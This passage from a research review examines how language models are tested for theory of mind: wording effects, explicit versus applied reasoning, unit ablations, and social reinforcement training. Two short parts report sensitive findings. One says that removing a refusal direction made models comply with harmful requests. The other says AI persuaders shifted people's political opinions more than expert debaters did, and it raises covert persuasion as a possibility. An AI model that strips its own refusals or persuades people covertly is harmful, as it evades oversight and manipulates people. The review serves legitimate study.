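More reasoning can also make the answers more one-sided. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results on reworded ToMi stories, in which some characters miss an object's move and others see it. With little reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right and 65.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. With a lot of reasoning, it got 99.5 and 28.5 per cent. The average was 64 per cent both times, but with more reasoning the model answered as if most characters were mistaken. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, did better on true-belief questions when it reasoned more, and stayed above 95 per cent on false-belief ones.

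### What the word "thinks" does

The largest study of single wording effects is by Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, who tested 41 open models on 192 short passages. There are 12 stories in 16 versions each. In half of the versions, a character sees someone move an object, and in the other half the character is away. Half end with a phrase such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and half with an action, such as David going to get the wine. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

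log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

A positive value counts as choosing the original place, which is correct only if the character missed the move.

In 14 of the 41 models (34 per cent), the log odds depended reliably on what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The best model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 per cent, while 613 people, who each read one passage, averaged 82.7. Accuracy was about 8 points higher with each tenfold increase in model size. The study left out proprietary models, so it does not show what the best current systems can do.

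Answer format mattered little here. When the researchers posed the task as a question to 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 per cent, but the best models did not improve.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether patterns in text could explain how people answer. They predicted people's answers from each model's log odds, then checked whether the predictions improved when they added whether the character had seen the move. They improved for every model, so the word statistics these models had learned do not fully explain people's sensitivity to what others know. But those statistics could explain why people were more likely to choose the original place when the passage used "thinks". The models showed the same effect, and its size in people was about average for the models. A possible reason is that speakers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or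 wrong. If we know the wine is in the fridge, and David does too, we usually say that he *knows* it.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the same 192 passages. The word "thinks" raised scores on false beliefs and lowered them on true ones. As an example of the problem, the table shows how often two sizes of OLMo 2, a fully open model, chose the original place before fine-tuning.

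| Model and wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 13 billion, action | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32 billion, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| 32 billion, action | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

The last column suggests that the smaller model did better with an action than with "thinks". What the character had seen made a large difference to its answers with an action, but with "thinks" the model chose the original place almost regardless of what the character had seen. Testing only false beliefs would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the model scored 94 per cent with "thinks" and 54 per cent, hardly better than chance, with an action.

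Across the 17 models, instruction tuning weakened this effect of wording, while training for reasoning strengthened it. The researchers also induced the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They took the average difference between the model's internal activity on "thinks" passages and on action passages, then added that difference to its activity while it read an action passage. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. This is good evidence that the wording itself affects the answer, at least in that model.

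### How tests can split one skill or merge several

Answer format can create a gap between a model's scores on two tests. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of questions from SocialIqa, which covers everyday situations, and ToMi, which tests beliefs about moved objects. When GPT-4 chose among options directly, it scored 79 per cent on SocialIQa and 70 on ToMi. When it reasoned step by step first, it scored 72 and 73. GPT-4 therefore seems better at everyday situations than at beliefs only when it answers directly.

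Scoring rules can also make a model seem to pass one test and fail another. On faux pas stories that Shapira and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent under a rule that credits a story only if all its answers are right. Holl-Etten and colleagues cite 74 per cent for questions scored individually. The two figures are compatible. If a model has a 0.74 probability of answering each of four questions correctly, and its errors are independent, it will answer all four correctly 0.74⁴ = 30 per cent of the time. A faux pas score under the strict rule will therefore look poor beside a false-belief score that counts each question separately. Ceiling effects can also hide a connection between two tests, as they do in studies of people.

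Other faults, such as leaked test questions and a shared answer format, make separate skills look like one. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may also train a proprietary model on the questions it failed. Writing new questions only partly solves the problem. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories for four of their tests and found that most models did about as well on them as on the originals. But they note that false-belief and faux pas stories have such a regular structure that a model could use a shortcut to answer even new ones.

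A shortcut that works on several tests can also make separate skills look like one. Suppose models differ only in how often they assume that a character doesn't know something. A model does this on a fraction *h* of questions and guesses between two answers on the rest. On false-belief and faux pas questions, where the character is always ignorant, its expected score is

*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ 2 = (1 + *h*) ÷ 2

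Apart from random variation, scores on the two tests would correlate perfectly, even though no model had understood any of the stories. Control stories in which the character does know would reveal this. The expected score on those stories is (1 − *h*) ÷ 2, so the average over both kinds is 50 per cent for every model, and the correlation disappears.

### Does failing a variant show that there was no skill?

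Ullman argues that a few telling failures should count more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplication problems but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers. Shapira and colleagues go further, arguing that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

Others reply that this standard would also exclude people, since the 757 people tested by Strachan and colleagues failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues add that written stories can mislead any reader. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a story that dwells on a label suggests that the character will rely on it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues doubt that the wording effect they found rules out real reasoning about beliefs, since learned patterns may interfere with such reasoning without replacing it.

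The comparison with people undermines the assumption that anyone with theory of mind would find the changes trivial, but as Hu and colleagues point out, the models still did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. A failure on a variant is good evidence that a model's success does not extend to that kind of case, but much weaker evidence about the cause, which could be a missing social inference, a misunderstanding of glass or an overlearned story pattern.

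How much the cause of a failure matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept strict tests that include every complication when a product could harm its users, because a wrong answer does damage whatever caused it. To decide which skills a model has, they recommend isolating the skill being tested, and describing and controlling for the other demands of the test.

### Checks before calling a gap a missing skill

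Researchers could test each skill in several formats. For both faux pas and false belief, they could use a yes-or-no question, a question about likelihood and a request for an explanation. If GPT-4 falls short on faux pas only in the yes-or-no format, the gap comes from how it answers. If it falls short in all three, a missing skill becomes more plausible. Researchers should score each format by the same rule on both tests and count hedged answers separately.

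**Tests need matched control items.** Every story about a character who doesn't know something needs a version in which the character does know it, with as few other changes as possible. The score should reflect the difference between the two, as in the OLMo 2 table. Altered stories also need a question about the physical facts. For the flower on the suitcase, researchers could ask whether Adu can see it from the door. A model that answers "no" has misread the scene, while one that answers "yes" and still says he will go to the chest has trouble reasoning about beliefs. People should answer the same items, in case the intended answer is less obvious than the author thinks.

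**Repeat the test, with enough different stories.** A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough. But repeating a few stories many times does not make up for having few stories. If *n* stories are each run *k* times, the error variance of the average score is

(variance between stories) ÷ *n* + (variance between runs of a story) ÷ (*n* × *k*)

Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of the time on average, and its chance of passing varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 30 points. The variance between stories is 0.09, and the average variance between runs of the same story is 0.15. With 15 stories, the standard error of the pass rate is 12.6 points for a single run of each story and 8.2 points for 15 runs. More runs of the same stories cannot reduce it below 7.7 points. With 60 stories and a single run of each, it is 6.3 points.

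## Do models that answer questions about minds also act on the answers?

Models often don't act on their answers. Many can say what a person knows, but then predict or judge that person's behaviour as if the person knew something else. Researchers call the first ability explicit theory of mind. Applied theory of mind is the ability to use a person's mental state to predict, judge or act, and the safety assessment of GPT-4o rated it separately. The size of the gap between the two abilities depends on the model and on how the test defines "applied".

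### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested both abilities on the same stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it from a supermarket shelf to the till. Three questions follow:

1. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

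The benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories about hidden facts, such as a flaw in a second-hand item. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers approved on every point. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so a reader has to realise unprompted that Mary cannot see into the can. Each question has two options, so guessing earns 50 per cent. The researchers tested 21 models, including some that they added in a later revision. These are six of them:

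| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 79.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the character was unaware, but it wrongly called the character's behaviour unreasonable in about 85 per cent of the stories. Guessing would have been wrong only about half the time, so the model seems to have judged the character by what the reader knows.

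The average is misleading. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, averages slightly higher than GPT-4o because it scored at chance on the third question, which GPT-4o consistently got wrong.

Across the 21 models, scores on the first two questions correlate at 0.71, so models that are better at working out what people know also tend to be better at predicting what those people will do. Scores on the third question correlate at −0.17 with the first and 0.12 with the second. These low correlations arise partly because several weak models scored near 50 on the third question and several stronger ones scored below 25, so they are weaker evidence of a separate skill of judgement than they seem.

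Like the original faux pas stories, these stories lack controls, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question and "yes" to the third. Llama-3.2-1B beat the reasoning model o3-mini (85.4 per cent) on the first question, possibly because it tends to answer "no". A model that calls every action with a bad outcome unreasonable would score zero on the third.

### What closes the gap

Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answer to the first question before asking the others. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent on behaviour and from 15.3 to 42.2 on judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained slightly less on behaviour (67.0 to 96.9) but much more on judgement (24.9 to 84.1).

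A simple calculation shows what these scores could mean. Suppose a model works out what the character knows in a fraction *e* of stories, and uses this in a fraction *u* of those. In all other stories it answers as if the character knew everything, which is always wrong. Then

applied score = *e* × *u*

For GPT-4o, *e* is 0.956. Its behaviour score implies that the model took the character's ignorance into account in 52 per cent of the stories where it recognised that ignorance, and in 87 per cent after a reminder. For judgement, the reminder raises the share only from 16 to 44 per cent.

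Telling models to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o's output discussed the danger at some length and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but it didn't account for the fact that the neighbour could not see the snake.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models are unable to use what they know about a person, or are able to but don't. They tested three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using reminders, a solved example in the prompt, and brief extra training. On *SimpleToM*, the solved example was always a question about behaviour. For the training, they adjusted a small set of added weights in three steps on solved questions from the same part of the benchmark, then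 reset the weights before the next question.

| Model and question | No help | Reminder | Solved example | Reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | 28.9% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgement | 26.2% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, behaviour | 50.7% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, judgement | 74.0% | 85.4% | 45.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | 69.6% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
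| GPT-oss-20B, judgement | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.8% | 18.7% |

Most of Llama's gain on behaviour came from the reminder, since training alone raised its score only to 37.1 per cent. The solved example helped all three models predict behaviour but made Llama and Qwen worse at judging it. If both tasks relied on one skill and the example had improved it, both scores should have risen. The example may instead have taught the models something about how to answer prediction questions.

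The gap is much smaller on two other benchmarks, OpenToM and DynToM. On SimpleToM, the three models scored 21 to 72 points higher on explicit questions than on applied ones. On OpenToM, which contrasts a character's attitude to an event with what the character can infer from it, the difference was −1 to 9 points. On DynToM, it was −7 to 14 points. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes, and its applied questions ask how their mental states are related or change. These differences are not strictly comparable because the benchmarks offer different numbers of answer options, so guessing produces different scores.

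Solved examples raised Qwen's score on OpenToM's applied questions from 38.0 to 66.5 per cent and Llama's from 40.9 to 61.5, but lowered GPT-oss's from 35.9 to 26.2. On DynToM, the researchers also gave the models a table of the characters' mental states in each scene. Qwen scored 38.4 per cent overall with a table of its own answers and 42.2 with a table of the correct ones. The other two models gained about a point or less from the correct table, so their main difficulty was connecting the mental states across scenes rather than working out each one.

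The gap between two of one model's scores may come partly from the scoring method, which may even change which of two models does better. Gu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found Llama far better at judgement, by 54.6 to 23.4 per cent. Saxena and colleagues used the same stories and found Qwen far better, by 74.0 to 26.2. Gu and colleagues asked for the letter of an answer, while Saxena and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of the words in each option, which tends to favour short options.

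### Producing a false belief by acting

Predicting what Mary will do is still answering a question. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models change what characters believe by moving characters and objects between rooms. Characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. The model has to put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her out, and then move it to the cabinet.

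The study used 600 tasks, and 440 of them involved a false belief. Some tasks combined up to three goals, or concerned what one person believes about another's belief. For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal is met and asked the model about each belief and location in it. A model passed the story version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows how the four strongest of the six models did on the false-belief tasks.

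| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting | Passed by acting, if it passed by answering | Passed by acting, if it failed by answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on answering and acting. Models that answer well can therefore differ widely in how well they act. This doesn't show that the two abilities conflict, because there are only four models and their answering scores are within eight points of each other. The two older models in the study, both versions of Claude Haiku, passed at most 10 per cent of the tasks by answering and almost none by acting, so including them would make the correlation between answering and acting scores positive.

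The last two columns compare the two versions task by task. Models were 7 to 21 percentage points more likely to succeed at acting on a task when they had answered all the questions about it correctly. GPT-5 still succeeded at acting 72.5 per cent of the time when it had not, so its wrong answers are a poor predictor of failure at acting. Slater and colleagues suggest that training as an agent may have made GPT-5 better at the acting version.

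People passed about 55 per cent of the false-belief tasks in the version that required acting, more than any model except GPT-5. The researchers recruited 40 online workers, who used a click-and-drag display and first had to pass two practice tasks. These workers did not take the question version.

GPT-5's results also suggest that applied theory of mind is more than one skill. It did best of all at producing false beliefs, but it judged only 40 per cent of the characters in *SimpleToM* correctly.

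### Agreeing on a word without talking

A Schelling point is a choice that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game on this idea. Two copies of a model play, for example, a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and they win if they pick the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

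- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows that.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "bicycle", which doesn't depend on either.

Both players always know which of these situations they are in. The researchers tested 14 models in ten scenarios, with three situations and three prompts each, for a total of 1,260 games.

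Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. Most other models did so in about 20 to 30 per cent of games when only one player knew the other's job. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, so these models did better than chance, but not by much. When neither player knew the other's job, most models nearly always failed, and even Gemini struggled, unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most models reached 10 to 30 per cent.

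In many of the failed games, a model's written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still chose different words. Rocca and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is tracking and predicting other people's mental states and behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is using those inferences to make sensible decisions. This differs from the distinction between explicit and applied, since Gu and colleagues count predicting that Mary will pay as applied, but it would be literal here.

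The study has no question-answering scores for the same models, but two of them had been tested on *SimpleToM*, where Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the characters knew 88 per cent of the time and Qwen-2.5-7B 76 per cent. The study also has no human players, so we do not know whether people would settle on "bicycle". Each model played only ten games for each combination of situation and prompt, so a score of 30 per cent is only three wins. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the models' reasoning, including its own, and have not yet measured how well its classifications agree with people's.

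### Persuading people

Persuasion may be a strong test of applied theory of mind, because a persuader has to change what a real person thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in 18,978 written conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking with a persuader. The AI persuaders, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved it by 8.3 points, and ordinary online workers moved it by 4.7. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

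This advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information a model can supply, rather than from a better understanding of the other person. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also produced the intended false beliefs in only about a third of Slater and colleagues' tasks.

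An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. The fixed message achieved about two-thirds of a conversation's effect, although it could not respond to anything the reader said.

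Success at persuasion may also depend on the setting. Suppose a chatbot changed people's opinions a lot when it argued openly in one conversation, but hardly at all when it slipped arguments into chats about other things. Its score for open persuasion would be a poor guide to how well it persuades covertly.

Even so, such a difference would not prove that the two require separate skills. People might meet far fewer arguments in the covert chats, and a model might do equally well at both given equal opportunity. To tell whether the skills are separate, researchers would have to test many models in both settings and see whether the same ones do best. A single "persuasion" score is also hard to interpret because it depends on message length, whether the AI can reply to the reader, and whether the researchers measure opinions or donations.

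### Separate skills, or one skill and other demands?

The gap between scores on explicit questions and applied tasks could mean that models have one skill for recognising mental states and another for using them. It could also mean that they have a single skill, but that applied tasks also require attention and planning.

For predicting behaviour, the second reading fits better. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether someone's mental state matters and how deeply to reason about it, and then making the right inference. Asking what Mary knows settles the first step for the model, and so does a reminder. Standard false-belief stories do much the same by describing who was present when an object moved. GPT-4 matched people on those stories, which also involve predicting behaviour because they ask where someone will look. On *SimpleToM*,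 where nothing draws attention to what the character can see, it predicted behaviour correctly only 63 per cent of the time. Like failures caused by altered wording, this shows that a model does not use a skill reliably, but it does not show that the model lacks the skill.

Inattention does not explain every failure. Even with reminders, GPT-4o and Llama scored well below 50 per cent on judgement, and giving models the correct table of mental states barely helped on DynToM. In the word game, some players described each other's knowledge correctly and still chose badly. In these cases the model had the relevant information. It may have lacked a social skill or the ability to combine several facts, or it may have had a different idea of what "reasonable" means.

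Planning could explain some failures in Slater and colleagues' tasks, because a model has to achieve all its goals at once but can answer questions one at a time. Beliefs also seem to add a difficulty of their own. Both models and people were better at getting objects and characters to the right places than at producing the right beliefs, and asking for a false belief instead of a true one reduced the odds of success about five times as much in acting as in answering. Planning may still explain part of that second result, because producing a false belief often takes extra moves to get a character out of the way.

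A control task could separate poor planning from poor reasoning about minds. Instead of making Olivia believe that the laptop is in the drawer, a model could make sure a security camera's last photograph shows it there, then move the laptop to the cabinet. The moves would be the same, but no one would have to believe anything. If a model did equally badly on both versions, its problem would be planning. If it succeeded with the camera but failed with Olivia, a weakness specific to reasoning about minds would be more likely.

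## Do changes inside a model move its social skills together?

Changes inside a model sometimes affect several of its social skills together, but there is little evidence that the connection between those skills is social. Switching off the units that respond to stories about beliefs also lowers a model's scores on pragmatics, but it lowers scores about as much on a non-social test of which object is in which box. Training on social questions improved scores on most of the untrained social tests in one study and on almost none in another.

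Altering a single model can reveal more about shared mechanisms than comparing scores across models, because differences in size and training can make those scores correlate on their own. The altered model's size and original training stay the same, so if two abilities decline together, the alteration affected both. But it may have only damaged the model in general, so researchers also need to do equal damage elsewhere in the model and test abilities that should be unaffected.

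### Switching off units that respond to minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues did this in 20 open models, as the second half of the study that found a correlation between theory of mind and pragmatics. A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer of the network passes on to the next. For each model, the researchers took these steps:

1. They gave the model stories that require reasoning about mental states, and control stories that do not.
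2. They recorded every unit's activity just before the model answered.
3. They selected the units whose activity differed significantly between the two kinds of story, up to 1 per cent of all units.
4. They set those units to zero and tested the model again on theory of mind, pragmatics and language.
5. They repeated the test after zeroing an equal number of control units, whose activity had differed least.

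The stories come in four sets, with 1,400 items in all. One set contrasts false beliefs and thwarted desires with outdated photographs, mechanical events and plain descriptions. Another contrasts irony and deceit with literal and meaningless remarks, and a third contrasts deliberate harm with accidents. The fourth uses economic games. In one, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The mental question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

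Averaged over all the models and ways of selecting units, scores on theory of mind and pragmatics both fell further than after the control ablation, but the extra drop was small. The researchers estimated the drops with a type of regression that normally works in log-odds, log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is accuracy. On that scale, a model that starts at 70 per cent would drop to 64.5 on theory of mind and 63.4 on pragmatics, compared with 65.9 and 65.0 after zeroing the control units. Only about 1.5 points of each drop therefore came from the choice of units, and the rest came from zeroing units at all.

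If the selected units do something that theory of mind and pragmatics share, losing them should hurt pragmatics more than grammar and simple inference. The estimated loss was larger for pragmatics, but the difference could have been chance. On the language tests, the model in the example would fall to about 67 per cent, with an interval from a 2-point gain to an 8-point loss. The interval is so wide partly because there were only two language datasets. The experiment therefore did not establish that the damage spared language.

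### Which stories found the units that matter

The effect varies widely between the sets of stories, which the average does not show. The table again assumes a model that starts at 70 per cent accuracy, and shows how much further its accuracy would fall than after the control ablation. In the strict versions, a unit had to respond differently to every kind of mental story than to every kind of control story.

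| Stories used to select the units | Extra fall in theory of mind | Extra fall in pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 11 points | 12 points |
| Beliefs and desires | 6 | 5 |
| Beliefs and desires, strict | 3 | 3 |
| Irony and deceit | −1 | −1 |
| Irony and deceit, strict | −3 | −3 |
| Deliberate harm | −3 | −2 |
| Beliefs, desires, irony and deceit, strict | −1 | −2 |
| All four sets together | −1 | 1 |

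The whole effect came from units selected with the game stories and the belief stories. Units selected with irony and deceit, the stories closest to pragmatics, mattered no more to pragmatics than the control units did. The irony units were concentrated in the last layers, while the belief units were in the middle and late layers. The researchers compared the units' positions but not how many units the sets shared, so the sets may overlap. Still, if all social reasoning ran on one group of units, pooling the four sets should have been a good way to find it, and the pooled selection did no more damage than the control.

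The design of the stories may explain some of this. In the irony set, the model had to label each remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right label was always "ironic" or "deceitful" for the mental stories and never for the controls. Units that differ just before the answer may only reflect which word comes next, which would fit their position in the last layers. In the game about Nora and Ben, the control answers are sums of money and the mental answers are sentences about people, so units selected with these items may respond to that difference. Zeroing the game units also clearly lowered the language scores, by about 8 points in the example, so their effect was not confined to social tests.

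### Keeping track of who and what

Thirteen of the models also took a test of entity tracking, in which the model reads a description of what several numbered boxes contain and chooses what is in one of them. The test involves no beliefs or desires, yet zeroing the belief units or the game units hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. For most ways of selecting units, entity tracking scores fell the most. Scores on tests of analogy fell less, or in a different pattern, so the damage was not equal across all reasoning.

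This is the study's most important result for deciding whether social reasoning is one capability. A reader following a false-belief story has to remember who was in the room and where the object was. A reader has to connect "Marvellous, right on time" with the late train to recognise that the remark is ironic. Theory of mind and pragmatics may overlap because both require keeping track of people, things and events, which a model also has to do for stories with no minds in them.

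The way the researchers selected the belief units makes this more likely. Two of the four kinds of control story in that set are static descriptions, such as the colour of a woman's raincoat. Units that track changes in a scene would respond more to the belief stories than to these descriptions, even if the units had nothing to do with beliefs. The strict version partly controls for this by also requiring units to respond differently to belief stories than to stories about outdated photographs, where something does change. The strict version did about half as much extra damage as the other version, although that gap could be chance.

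Two social skills may be separate even if they rely on the same units. For example, a model could use one record of who was where in two separate processes, one that works out beliefs and another that interprets remarks. Disabling the units that hold this record would then impair both skills.

### Two studies that found less

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) had already tried the same approach on language, mathematics and theory of mind. Zeroing theory-of-mind units affected scores on a theory-of-mind benchmark in some models but not others.

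A larger follow-up had clearly negative results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They selected units by comparing responses to ten false-belief stories and ten stories about outdated photographs, then zeroed the top 1 per cent. This did not lower accuracy on three false-belief benchmarks significantly more than zeroing random units or the units that had responded least. Zeroing units selected by comparing hard sums with easy ones lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks more than zeroing the units selected with the stories.

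The small number of stories may explain the failure. Some units will always be in the top 1 per cent, even if none responds to beliefs, and with only ten stories of each kind, many will stand out by chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues used 100 stories of each kind and got a positive result. Jamaa and colleagues also scored answers differently, by having the models write out their choice instead of comparing the probabilities of the options. Even so, the result for hard sums also suggests that theory-of-mind tests depend on something general, because hard sums and false-belief stories both require a model to keep track of several things at once.

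### A more precise way to intervene

Setting a unit to zero is crude because the unit may never be at zero in normal use. The change can then disrupt the rest of the network whatever the unit does. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that avoids this. They wrote pairs of questions that differ slightly but have opposite answers. For example, if Ali is in the bakery and sees the candle inside, he believes it is in the bakery, and if he sees it outside, he doubts it. They then scored each neuron, a unit inside one of the network's layers:

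score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × (how strongly the answer depends on the neuron)

A neuron scores high only if its activity responds to the change and influences the answer. The researchers identified the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with the values it would have had on the alternative version of the question. These values are wrong for the question being asked but within the neurons' usual range.

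| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models develop separate systems for the four kinds of task, much as the human brain does. The evidence is weakest for the social tasks, which appear to be the least unified of the four. Disabling neurons that matter for one social task hurt performance on other social tasks four times as much as on non-social tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.074). The 7.9-point fall on other social tasks was also small compared with the 32-point fall for formal reasoning.

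The overlap between neurons leads to a similar conclusion. Of the neurons most important for either of two social tasks, 8.6 per cent were in the sets for both. If the two sets are equal in size, each task shares about 16 per cent of its important neurons with the other. A social and a non-social task shared about 6 per cent. Two random sets would share about 0.1 per cent, so the social tasks have something in common, but most of the important neurons for one are not important for another.

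These nine tasks are simpler than the usual tests and don't cover false belief, faux pas or irony. Three are about emotions, such as how someone feels after winning a competition, and two ask whether an act was moral or appropriate. Some of the shared neurons may respond to whether an event is good or bad. The researchers checked that similar wording could not explain the overall grouping of the 46 tasks, but that check does not show what the social tasks have in common.

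Their results are also relevant to the choice to zero up to 1 per cent of units. When they selected 0.1 per cent of neurons, the overlap between tasks of the same kind was 4.3 times the overlap between tasks of different kinds. When they selected 1 per cent, it was 2.1 times. The most specialised neurons seem to be few, and a wide selection mixes them with neurons that many tasks use. The two studies counted different sorts of units, so the figures don't transfer directly.

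### Inferring mental states and attributing minds

A model may be able to work out what a character believes and still deny that a chatbot or a cheetah has a mind. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested whether this ability changes along with a model's willingness to attribute minds. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and often to avoid claiming to be conscious. The researchers undid part of this training in three small models, one Llama and two Gemma.

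They first measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. This difference is a direction, *r*, in the space of all possible activity. While the model was running, they removed whatever part of its activity *x* lay along that direction:

new activity = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*, where *r* has length 1

The altered models stopped refusing and rated other things as having more of a mind. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as robots, 2.3 for natural things such as the ocean and 1.6 for animals. Ratings for humans rose by 0.7, a borderline significant change. The models also rated their own consciousness 2.1 points higher and their own agency 2.9 points higher. Belief in God rose by 2.9.

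Theory-of-mind scores did not change significantly, and neither did general knowledge and reasoning. Theory-of-mind accuracy rose by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 0.8 on *SimpleToM*, and fell by 4.2 on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs. That fall was close to significant (*p* = 0.063), so a modest loss remains possible. Measurements inside the Llama model fit the main result. Safety training had turned the direction for attributing minds away from the safety direction, but the theory-of-mind direction had kept the same relation to the safety direction, on average across the layers.

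This is good evidence that a model's statements about its own mind are a poor guide to how well it can infer other people's beliefs. It is only indirect evidence about social skills, because attributing a mind to the ocean is an opinion, with no right answer to score. The alteration may also have changed what the models reported without changing any underlying estimate of what has a mind.

### Does training on one social test help with another?

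Several teams have trained models on social questions to test whether improvement in one social skill carries over to others. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 700 difficult questions modelled on *ToMBench*. The models earned rewards for correct answers, for reasoning in stages from social cues to a conclusion, and for being concise. This table shows their accuracy before and after training. The models did not train on the last six benchmarks.

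| Benchmark | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions from the training set | 34.0% | 48.5% | 39.8% | 62.8% |
| *ToMBench* | 63.6% | 65.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| *SimpleToM* (hidden facts) | 54.1% | 92.9% | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | 56.2% | 65.8% | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 53.1% | 68.0% | 59.2% | 70.1% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 84.4% | 85.0% | 68.8% | 87.6% |
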